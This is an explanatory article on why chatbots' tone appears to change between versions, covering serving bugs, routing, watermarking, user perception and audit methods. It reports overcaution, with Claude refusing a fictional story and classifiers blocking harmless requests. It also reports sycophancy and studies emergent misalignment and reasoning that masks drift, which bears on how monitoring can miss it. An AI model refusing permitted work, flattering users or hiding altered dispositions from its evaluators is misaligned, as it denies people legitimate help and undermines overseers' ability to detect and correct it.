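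Some faults are in the software and chips that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

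Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers as the previous message. One person could therefore get a series of poor replies while a colleague using the same model saw nothing wrong, and their conflicting reports could both be accurate.

Another bug occasionally gave a high probability to text that should hardly ever appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The last bug sometimes made the software that selects each word drop the most probable candidate. Whether this happened depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

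The stray Thai characters were an obvious change in the text. For the other bugs, Anthropic reports how many requests or which models they affected and says responses got worse, but it doesn't measure tone or register. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The company therefore had complaints about quality and a list of recent changes to its systems, but no clear way to connect the two.

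### Routing and memory

Software also sends messages to different models by design. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a *router* that chose between a quick answer and longer reasoning. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert* reports that users complained the responses felt cold and clinical. The new models, the router's choices or both could have caused this, and a user couldn't tell which from a single reply.

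A router can also make a change of style seem to come and go. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* reports that the February 2026 update gave a more measured tone to GPT-5.2 Instant, the version without reasoning steps, which the router can select automatically. A user whose questions sometimes went to the reasoning version would have seen the new tone in only some replies. This follows from how the system works, but OpenAI hasn't published any measurement of how much routing changes the style users see.

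When a new model and a change to memory arrive together, it is hard to tell which one altered the style of the replies. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in May 2026, it also expanded ChatGPT's personalisation. According to Axios, everyone was to get the model, but the extra personalisation went first to Plus and Pro subscribers on the web. A subscriber who found ChatGPT more familiar that week had therefore received both changes, while someone on the free plan had received only the new model. Comparing ChatGPT's replies to the two people might help, but their chat histories would also differ.

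The evidence that memory changes style is thin. OpenAI's remark about GPT-4o, that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, comes without numbers or examples.

### Watermarking

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that lets someone with the right key estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a passage.

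Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "grey" a 60% chance and "overcast" 40%. Ordinarily, a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Over many different sentences, the model should still write "grey" about 60% of the time, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage fit the pattern it produces. Raschka points out that the software does this while the model is writing, without retraining it.

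If the watermark works as described, it changes which word appears in a particular sentence without changing how likely the model is to choose each word. It therefore shouldn't make a model's tone warmer or give it a new verbal tic. Anthropic mentions that AI models seem to overuse "quietly" and sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y", but these habits have nothing to do with the watermark.

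One possible side effect is that repeated answers to a question vary slightly less than before, because the same few words always lead to the same calculated number. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it doesn't mention testing how much repeated answers vary.

404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that "grey" and "overcast" are not interchangeable to anyone who cares about writing. That is true, but a model without a watermark also chooses between them at random, and the article concedes that its complaint may be about AI-generated text in general.

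His criticism of the evidence is stronger. Google DeepMind, which developed the technique, had compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark, and the rates of thumbs-up ratings differed by only 0.01%. As the article says, such ratings are a poor measure of writing. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's A/B test had also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and gave no warning of a change that the public soon noticed. Similar ratings suggest that people liked both versions equally well, but the versions could still read differently. DeepMind also had people compare answers side by side, and they saw no difference in quality. Still, the best reason to expect no change in tone is how the method works.

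Because of when the watermark arrives, users who have read about it may still blame it, probably wrongly, for a change in tone. Anthropic says that Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 support the watermark from the start, and that the company is working on adding support to older ones. A new model therefore gets the watermark along with new weights, while an older model may get it without a version change.

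### Errors in what users observe

Sometimes a model's style seems to have changed when it hasn't, because a user has seen an unusual run of replies by chance. Suppose a model opens 30% of its replies with a compliment. The chance that a user's next five replies all begin with one is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Among a million users who each read five replies, about 2,400 will see five compliments in a row. Those users are the most likely to post about it, since users who saw the usual mixture have nothing to report.

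Users also change what they ask. Someone who wanted help with spreadsheets in spring and with a bereavement in autumn will probably get gentler replies in autumn from the same model. Such a shift can happen across a whole service. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Conversations sampled from each year might therefore differ in tone even if the model had stayed the same.

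One complaint can also prompt others. People who read that a model has become a flatterer start to notice compliments they would have ignored a week earlier. A hundred posts that follow a popular complaint are therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in what users say.

In both cases the complaints had a real basis. Willison (2026) made this point about Claude Code and added that the models themselves were not to blame, so users who blamed a change in the models were wrong about the cause. These cases can't show how reliable complaints usually are, because a company has little reason to publish a long investigation of complaints it found to be baseless.

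Finally, people often compare a new answer with one they remember. Someone who has read 200 answers from an old model probably remembers a few that were unusually funny or perceptive. An ordinary reply from the new model will seem flat next to those, but so would most of the old model's replies.

Large sets of saved conversations can show when a model's behaviour changed far better than memory can. *Mystery solved* describes an audit that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published in April 2026. It covered 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls. But the date of a change isn't enough to identify its cause when the developer altered several things around that time, and Anthropic had made three relevant changes to Claude Code within seven weeks.

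### When the developer doesn't know either

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins partly by counting the word and comparing the scores of responses with and without it. Most changes in manner are much harder to count. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, describes an example from Claude 4. When two copies of the model were left to talk freely, they soon turned to consciousness and philosophy, then to effusive gratitude, and then to a mood that Anthropic called "spiritual bliss", with mantras and spiral emojis.

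Fish had expected this to depend on careful prompting, but nearly all the conversations followed the same course even when he tried not to influence them. Bowman tried to reproduce a different kind of conversation he had seen online, full of prophecies about the end of the world. He wrote instructions meant to bring it about, but got almost none of it and saw the bliss instead.

When the interviewer asked what had changed between Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 to make this pattern more common, Fish replied that "we have a lot of uncertainty about this". He said that other Anthropic models also show it to varying degrees, and that Anthropic had only begun running such experiments while studying its newest models. Some of the apparent change could therefore be a result of the new testing.

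Bowman added that Anthropic's models are "so far from being controlled experiments" that comparing them reveals little about where the behaviour came from. They differ in pre-training, data, fine-tuning and the weight given to different parts of the fine-tuning. With so many differences at once, even someone with full access to two finished models can't tell which difference caused a new habit just by comparing them.

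Bowman thought part of the explanation was that fine-tuning teaches the models to take conversations in a slightly warmer and more curious direction. One such reply is merely pleasant, but the effect builds up when two copies respond to each other 50 times.

One of the interviewers, Clara Collier, objected that a process like this should make the conversations more and more manic. They instead wind down, and may end with many turns of near silence and a single candle emoji. Fish agreed that the shifts between phases were interesting but didn't explain them. He was also surprised that warmth led so consistently to this state and so rarely to any other extreme. He said Anthropic's researchers had hoped that somebody else would work out the cause once they had published the behaviour, but nobody had by the time of the interview.

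## How audits compare one version with the next

To explain a new habit, researchers first have to establish what changed between the two versions. They can give both versions the same prompts and compare the answers. If they have the weights, they can also compare the models' internal activity. An early comparison caused a public dispute because people mistook a change in format for a loss of ability.

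### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

In the summer of 2023, many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June snapshots. One test was to identify whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

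Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't.

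A revised version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June score is close to that baseline, but the March score still looks too high for a model that was only guessing. The choice of numbers may partly explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. About four in five of the non-primes in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version may have recognised these easier cases as non-primes.

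The change in style may also have made the answers worse. When prompted to think step by step, the March version of GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No" without any steps. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the written steps were largely for show, since the model listed the divisors it needed to check and then skipped the divisions. But asking for steps raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, while it made almost no difference to the June version's.

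The coding test is a clearer example of a change in format. Chen and colleagues sent each answer to 50 programming problems straight to an automatic checker. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put marks around its code that make a chat window display it as code, and the checker couldn't run answers that included them. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%.

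The June version had become worse at following the instruction to give only the code, but there was no sign that it had become worse at programming. It isn't certain that it had become better, either, because two equally good models attempting 50 problems each would differ by 18 points or more about 6% of the time.

A change in format can also look like a gain in ability. In another test, a program that searched Wikipedia needed GPT-4 to reply in a fixed format. The share of correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often didn't follow the format, even when it found the right answer.

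Chen and colleagues also asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, a useful check that many later comparisons lack. The March version's answers changed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain.

### Comparing versions by their answers alone

A fixed set of tests can only find changes in what it measures. *Model diffing* means searching for systematic differences between two models without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried this using only the models' answers, so anyone who can send prompts to two versions could do the same.

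The researchers took 1,000 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collected one response to each prompt from each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each pair of responses and listed the differences, for example that model A was wordier. The researchers replaced the models' names with a placeholder and grouped descriptions with similar meanings, so that "model A is wordier" and "model B is wordier" would end up in the same group. Gemini summed up each group as one hypothesis, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to the model that most of the descriptions had named. They discarded the hypothesis if less than 65% of the descriptions in the group had named that model.

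A language model can easily see patterns that aren't there, so the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of responses, Gemini acted as a judge and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. It didn't know which model the hypothesis was about, and the order of the responses was random. If the judge picks the expected model *R* times and the other model *W* times in *n* cases, then

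frequency = (R + W) / n

accuracy = R / (R + W)

Frequency measures how often a behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it distinguishes the two models. Earlier work combined them into a single score, (R − W) / n, where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong identifications and n is the total number of cases. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. So does one that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

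Kempf and colleagues used the method to compare the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview dated September 2025. One hypothesis was that the preview used more tables. On the new prompts, this hypothesis had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%. The researchers also checked it without a language model, by searching the responses for the characters that make up a table. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. Equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The stable version's writing was more conversational and narrative. None of these changes had been documented before.

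These are all changes of register, and some were much less clear-cut than the tables. The hypothesis that the preview used more headings and distinct sections applied in 87.4% of cases, but its accuracy was only 70.0%. The method's hypotheses about the two Gemini versions had an average accuracy of 63.4%, compared with more than 87% for models that the researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently. Two releases of a commercial model can evidently be much harder to tell apart than the models that researchers usually test their methods on.

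Kempf and colleagues also tried a method based on a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI's researchers had used to find the "toxic persona" feature. A separate model processes both sets of responses, and the software looks for features that are active more often for one set. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but this one tended to find smaller details. For example, it registered the new tables as an increase in vertical bars and hyphens.

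### What the answers gave away and what they hid

To find out what a method misses, researchers test it on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Comparing two commercial versions can't show this because nobody has a complete list of their differences.

One audit examined a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. The audit produced the hypothesis that the trained model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This hypothesis applied in 17 of the 500 cases (3.4%) and was correct in all 17. Someone who compared 20 pairs of responses would have had about an even chance of seeing no example. The hypothesis's true accuracy could also be lower than 100%, because a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would still get 17 out of 17 about 5% of the time.

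The same model's responses had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) compared with 496 for the original. The hypothesis about shorter answers applied in 82.6% of cases. Users would have noticed the short answers at once, but the harmful advice mattered far more and appeared much less often.

The other model organism was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method revealed this assumption. Both showed that the model's answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, and one also showed that the model invented facts. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the training.

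The researchers investigated why the methods had missed the model's trained assumption that the user is female. They asked the model "What should I wear to a wedding?" and confirmed that the training had worked. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the assumption much chance to appear. The researchers collected 200 more responses to each of those prompts from both models, and two judges found that each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts also found no significant difference between the models.

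The judge was also unreliable on this trait. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women" in nearly the same words, and Gemini counted only one of them as assuming the user was female. When a comparison finds no difference, the trait may not have come up in the prompts, or the judge may have missed it.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Most users compare a handful of replies, which is enough to spot only very large changes. The number needed depends on how common the trait was before and how much it changed. For two independent sets of responses, a standard approximation is

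n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *n* is the number of responses from each version, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the trait's true rates before and after. The 7.85 reflects two choices. A *significance level* of 5% means that if nothing has changed, the test will wrongly report a change 5% of the time. A *power* of 80% means that if the rates really are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the test will detect the change 80% of the time.

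| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Responses needed from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 13.9% | 58 |
| LaTeX equations in the same model | 5.2% | 11.1% | 334 |
| Opening compliments (invented) | 30% | 35% | 1,374 |
| A rare verbal tic (invented) | 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

The figure of 58 responses is only rough, because that many from the stable version would probably contain no tables. Still, a patient user could confirm the increase in tables in an afternoon, whereas confirming that a stylistic habit had doubled from 1% to 2% would take more than 4,600 responses in total.

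Changes in conduct can be rarer still. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, considers how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Under the formula, detecting such a rise reliably requires about 4,050 responses per version, and the formula does not account for the judge's mistakes.

The responses also have to be independent. Someone who asks the same question 2,316 times will learn little about the model's general habits. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of most of his questions, but he counts each question as one unit in the statistics because the answers to its paraphrases tend to agree. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) similarly uses some prompts to generate hypotheses and others to test them, and keeps all the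 responses to any one prompt in the same group.

An audit can need fewer prompts if it gives both versions the same ones. Some questions lead to compliments much more often than others, and this variation largely cancels out when a researcher compares the two answers to each question instead of two overall averages.

Testing many hypotheses can produce false alarms. Suppose two versions are identical and a researcher tests 40 unrelated hypotheses about how they differ, each at the 5% level. On average, two will seem to be confirmed, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A user who rereads old chats looking for anything that has changed does much the same thing without counting the hypotheses. The remedy is to write down the suspected change and then test it on new prompts, preferably with a stricter threshold when testing several suspected changes.

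Kaplan adds two checks borrowed from how laboratories calibrate their scales. In a *null test*, he compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. When he finds no change between two versions, he states how large a change the test could have missed. For example, a model that uses "goblin" in 1% of its responses will produce 300 in a row without the word about 5% of the time. A user who has seen 300 such responses can therefore rule out a rate of 5%, but not quite 1%.

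### What access to a model's internals adds

A response contains only the words the model picked, although it assigned probabilities to many others. Some developers let outsiders see part of these probabilities. An auditor could then see directly that the chance of an opening compliment had risen from 10% to 15% between versions, without sampling hundreds of replies.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares two models in this way and reports that the probabilities can reveal effects of fine-tuning that don't show in the models' answers, even on text unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared the probabilities that pairs of models gave to words in a collection of about 80 million. They found differences in how well the models predicted particular formatting and sentence structures, even when the models' average scores on the whole collection were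 almost the same.

The extra detail isn't always meaningful. Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in a response where the two Gemini versions' probabilities differed most. They mostly found trivial differences, such as whether an equation started with one dollar sign or two, and whether a list of options had headings or bold text.

People with the weights of both versions can also compare the models' internal activity. A model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers. A *crosscoder* is a tool trained on two models' lists for the same text. It learns a set of features, each with one pattern of numbers for model A and another for model B. For any piece of text, it calculates how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying each model's patterns by those strengths and adding up the results should approximately reproduce that model's list.

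If a feature matters only to model A, its pattern for model B should be close to zero. Researchers measure this with

share of A = size of A's pattern / (size of A's pattern + size of B's pattern)

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means only A uses it. The standard crosscoder is poor at finding features that only one model uses, because its training favors features that help reproduce both models' activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore reserves some features for each model alone.

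One audit compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To test whether a feature affected behaviour, the researchers turned it up or down while the model was writing. Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. It normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but turning the feature down led to a more truthful answer, and turning it up led to something like propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning it up led to claims of American superiority, and turning it down had no clear effect.

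Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but not the feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned that feature up, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Turning it down made the model try to supply lyrics and other protected text, though it mostly made them up.

Turning a feature up or down is an experiment, so these results are better evidence of cause and effect than a difference in the answers would be. But they concern how the finished model works, not how it came to work that way. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't claim to know whether the developers trained these behaviours deliberately or the models learned them from their data.

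Most of the features that the tool assigned to one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied when the researchers retrained the crosscoder. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four, but some narrower political features appeared in only two or three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can also cause false alarms by changing the pattern that represents a feature, because the tool may then report the feature as new even though the original model had it.

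Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that such a tool could have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. That is possible, but nobody has tested it. When the article appeared, the researchers hadn't applied the method to any frontier model. In preliminary experiments, it also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison many updates require.

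### When a model's answers stay the same

The best reason to look inside a model is that its answers may not show a change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Llama 3.1 8B answers immediately, while Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing first.

He then tested the models by offering them more resources or independence than their tasks required, asking whether they would accept being stopped or modified, and making plainly harmful requests. He also used other researchers' published software to measure how far the models' internal activity had moved along directions associated with particular traits.

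In Llama, the two measurements agreed, and both moved further as the share of harmful advice grew. In Qwen, the internal activity moved steadily, but even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the answers were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. The answers changed when the share reached 90%.

Kaplan then switched off Qwen's reasoning and asked the questions again. This time the answers also shifted steadily, closely matching the internal measurements. The written reasoning had been about as well behaved as the answers, which suggests Qwen was not using it to plan how to hide bad intentions. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the change, perhaps half as much as the actual reasoning did, though Kaplan is less sure of this estimate. He thinks reasoning before answering overrides the model's altered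 inclinations.

The experiment shows that two comparisons of the same weights can reach opposite conclusions if they use different reasoning settings. Operators change these settings, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. If they reduce a model's reasoning, users may see behaviour that an earlier round of training caused and blame whatever the company did most recently. The experiment doesn't show how often commercial updates have hidden effects, because it involved two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose.

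Anyone able to switch off the model's reasoning could have found the problem from its answers, but the internal measurements revealed a change under the ordinary settings, where the answers gave no reason to look for one.

A single overall score would also have hidden the change. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the average didn't change, although two of them shifted clearly. Kaplan chose those two for the main experiment and wrote new questions for them so that he wouldn't count a chance result twice.

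### Which tests can show that training was the cause

All these methods can show that two versions differ. To show that training, or one part of it, caused the difference, researchers have to compare models or conversations that are alike in every other respect. The table starts with the test that is easiest for outsiders.

| Test | What it can show | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot, with and without a system prompt | How much the prompt contributes | Anyone with access through the API who knows the prompt |
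| Two snapshots with the same prompt and settings | Whether the trait differs between the trained models | Anyone with API access to both |
| Copies saved at different points in training | When the trait appeared | The developer, or anyone if the copies are public |
| Training with and without one reward | Whether that reward contributes to the trait | The developer, or researchers working on an open model |

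Removing the system prompt is a true experiment because the weights stay the same. If a model gushes with the prompt and writes plainly without it, the prompt is causing the gushing. If it gushes either way, the trait probably comes from training, though any part of training could be responsible. This test is hard for outsiders, who often don't know the prompt a chat app uses. The New York Times could test Grok's prompts because it had their texts.

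Comparing two snapshots under the same instructions rules out most explanations involving the product. But a model's name may not identify a single snapshot. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider could point at an updated version. By the second test, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Without fixed snapshots, auditors can't tell whether such a reversal comes from new weights or from other changes to the service.

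Even when an audit compares fixed snapshots, a difference between them could come from anything the developer changed in training. That is why Juzek and Ward couldn't trace the words Llama overuses to human ratings just by comparing the Base and Instruct models.

Developers can narrow this down with *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that they save during training. If a habit is absent before reinforcement learning and common afterwards, the example responses used earlier can't be the whole explanation. In an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research papers on how language models work internally, researchers track how features change as they switch the model and the data separately. This can distinguish the effects of the two, but it requires both the checkpoints and their training datasets.

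Timing alone may not show which reward caused a change in style, because a developer may apply many rewards at the same stage. An audit of the reward scores, like OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins, can identify a reward that may have caused the change, but it can't measure how much that reward changed the finished model.

The strongest test is to train the model again without the suspected reward and keep everything else the same. Training involves chance, so the developer may need several runs with the reward and several without it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 6% of responses when trained with the reward and in 4% when trained without it. If repeated runs with the same reward vary by two or three percentage points, the difference may be due to chance. Because rewards can interact, the result would apply only when the reward is combined with the others used in that training.

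Outsiders can run this kind of experiment on small open models, as Kaplan did when he varied only the share of harmful advice, to test whether a kind of training can produce a trait. Only the developer can test whether that training produced the trait in ChatGPT or Claude, because the test requires repeating the original training with one part removed.

Outsiders may lose the chance to compare two snapshots. Once a developer withdraws a version, outsiders have only the answers that somebody saved. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months.

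## What a user can infer from a change in tone

A user who notices a new tone usually can't prove what caused it, but they can compare possible causes. The change is evidence for one cause only to the extent that it is more likely under that cause than under the others. If an assistant starts opening its replies with compliments, the cause could be new training, an edited system prompt, or chance. The compliments alone do little to distinguish these explanations, so the user needs a test whose result would depend on the cause.

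### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that new training caused the compliments, a 50% chance that a changed prompt or setting did, and a 20% chance that it was luck or their own perception. They send the same prompts through the API, without a system prompt, to the snapshot that the app uses, and the compliments disappear. Bayes' theorem gives the revised probability of each cause:

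P(cause, given the result) = P(cause) × P(result, given the cause) / P(result)

P(result) is the sum of the three products in the table.

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance that the compliments disappear | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Changed prompt or settings | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 66% |
| Chance or perception | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 30% |

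(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

If training had caused the compliments, they would probably have persisted in the test, because it uses the trained weights. The 0.1 allows for a trained habit that appears only when a system prompt asks for a certain personality. If a prompt or setting had caused them, they would usually have disappeared, unless the test kept that setting, as it might keep the default amount of reasoning. If they had come from an unlucky run of replies, they would seldom have appeared again.

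Training now looks unlikely, but the test barely separated the other two causes, a prompt or setting and chance, because both made its result likely. Repeating the prompts in new chats in the app would help distinguish them. Suppose the compliments would return there with probability 0.9 if training or a prompt or setting were responsible, and 0.1 if the user had seen an unusual run of replies by chance. If they do return, the probabilities become 7% for training, 89% for a prompt or setting and 4% for chance.

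Had the compliments survived the first test, training would have risen to 69%, with 26% for a prompt or setting and 5% for chance.

The first test assumes that the app and the API serve the same weights, which users often can't check. If the developer has put a newly trained model only in the app, the compliments will be missing from the API even though training caused them. Raising the 0.1 to 0.8 to allow for this gives 29%, 49% and 22%, close to the user's starting probabilities. A user who sees a one-in-four chance that the weights differ would use 0.275 (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8), which puts the probability that training caused the change at about 12%.

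The starting probabilities matter too. If the developer had announced a new model that morning, the user might reasonably have started with a 70% probability that training caused the change, 20% that a prompt or setting did, and 10% that it was chance. The same test result would then have lowered the probability of training to 22%.

Claude Code provides a small real example of this kind of test. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that the tool's software can add the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the note that accompanies a saved code change, and that users can turn this feature off. Several users reported that the model then typed the line itself. Since the line still appeared with the feature off, it must also have come from the model's habits or its remaining instructions.

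### Claude Opus 4.7's prose

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A writer who had used Claude as a partner on a book complained in *Why I'm falling out of love with Claude*, published by Future of Being Human, that the new model filled its drafts with clichés. He said it got worse the more guidance he gave it about his own style.

He was comparing the models from memory. He wrote that he had fallen in love with Opus 4.5 "a year ago", but according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025), that model came out on November 24, 2025, about five months before Opus 4.7. Either his dates were wrong or some of the prose he remembered came from an older model. He also wondered whether he was just developing an allergy to AI-speak.

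One of his readers assumed the cause was a safety upgrade to make Claude less sycophantic, but neither of them offered evidence. Training against flattery might change a model's prose, but so might many other changes, and those are at least as likely to produce clichés.

The best measurement, reported by Jadhav, is one user's count of the word "load-bearing", which appeared 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12.0 times in Opus 4.7. Jadhav considers one person's count little evidence for a 24-fold increase, but has no doubt that use of the word jumped, because so many people complained about it. The complaints are weaker evidence than Jadhav suggests, since people who read about a verbal tic start to notice it.

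The timing suggests that Claude's habit of using "load-bearing" came from training rather than from a line in the prompt. A user filed a bug report about the word on April 26, six days after Anthropic removed the instruction about length from Claude Code, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation. In July, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models. Users still reported the word in Opus 5, even after adding their own rules against it. If the habit had depended on a line in the prompt, it would probably have disappeared during these changes. The timing doesn't show whether the habit came from the example responses, a reward or something else.

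Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems that April explained neither the clichés nor the fondness for "load-bearing".

### Claude's tendency to push back

In *I used to love Claude* (July 2026), Grush complained that Claude had become preachy over the previous few weeks. He had asked for help with a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, even after he explained that the story was fiction. When he tried the same prompts in a new conversation with the same model, Sonnet 5, it wrote the scenario without objecting.

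Grush's second attempt was a good check, and its result weakens the case that the model changed. If a model had always refused such requests 20% of the time, two attempts would produce one refusal and one success 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), so Grush could have seen what he described without any update.

In a poll in his article, 36% of 168 voters said Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% reported no problems. People who click on an article about a fault are more likely to have experienced it, so the poll can't show how common the problem was.

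Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safety measures to satisfy the US government, which had called another Claude model, Fable 5, a security risk. He pointed out that the problem affected several models. If older models changed at the same time, the cause is more likely to be something outside their weights, such as a new system prompt or filter. But Grush had the most trouble with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6, and the least with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A measure applied to the whole service would not obviously produce that pattern.

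Anthropic had measured something similar in May 2026, using more than 300,000 anonymised conversations. According to The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, Sonnet 4.6 tended to affirm users' ideas, while Opus 4.7 openly criticised those ideas and questioned users' assumptions. This roughly reverses Grush's ranking, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because a model can criticise a business plan and still help with it, or refuse to write a story without criticising its plot. People also bring different tasks to different models, and the study covered only two weeks, which came before most of what Grush described.

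The study also found that Claude was warmer in Arabic, and Anthropic wasn't sure why. A user who switches languages could therefore see a different tone from the same model.

Anthropic has confirmed that it sometimes changes Claude's behaviour without retraining it. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it says it largely dealt with some worse responses about suicide and self-harm by updating the Claude app's system prompt, and was working on a training fix for later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the company's *classifiers*, separate programs that screen conversations, would continue to block some harmless requests. These classifiers mainly cover fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so they are unlikely to explain a refusal to write about aliens and religion. Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed Grush's explanation.

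### "Claudish"

The complaints about "Claudish" concern register more than tone. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes Claudish as a style that uses technical expressions such as "gated on" to state complicated relationships in very few words. *Compile by Training* (2026), which presents a translator between Claudish and plain English, also lists explicit contrasts and compounds ending in "-shaped" as features of the style.

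The blogger slhck gives the example of Claude writing "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". He found this style more common after Claude had reasoned at length or used many tools, and telling it to use plain English didn't always help. He also noticed that when Claude revised a report, it often described the corrections instead of writing text that a new reader could follow.

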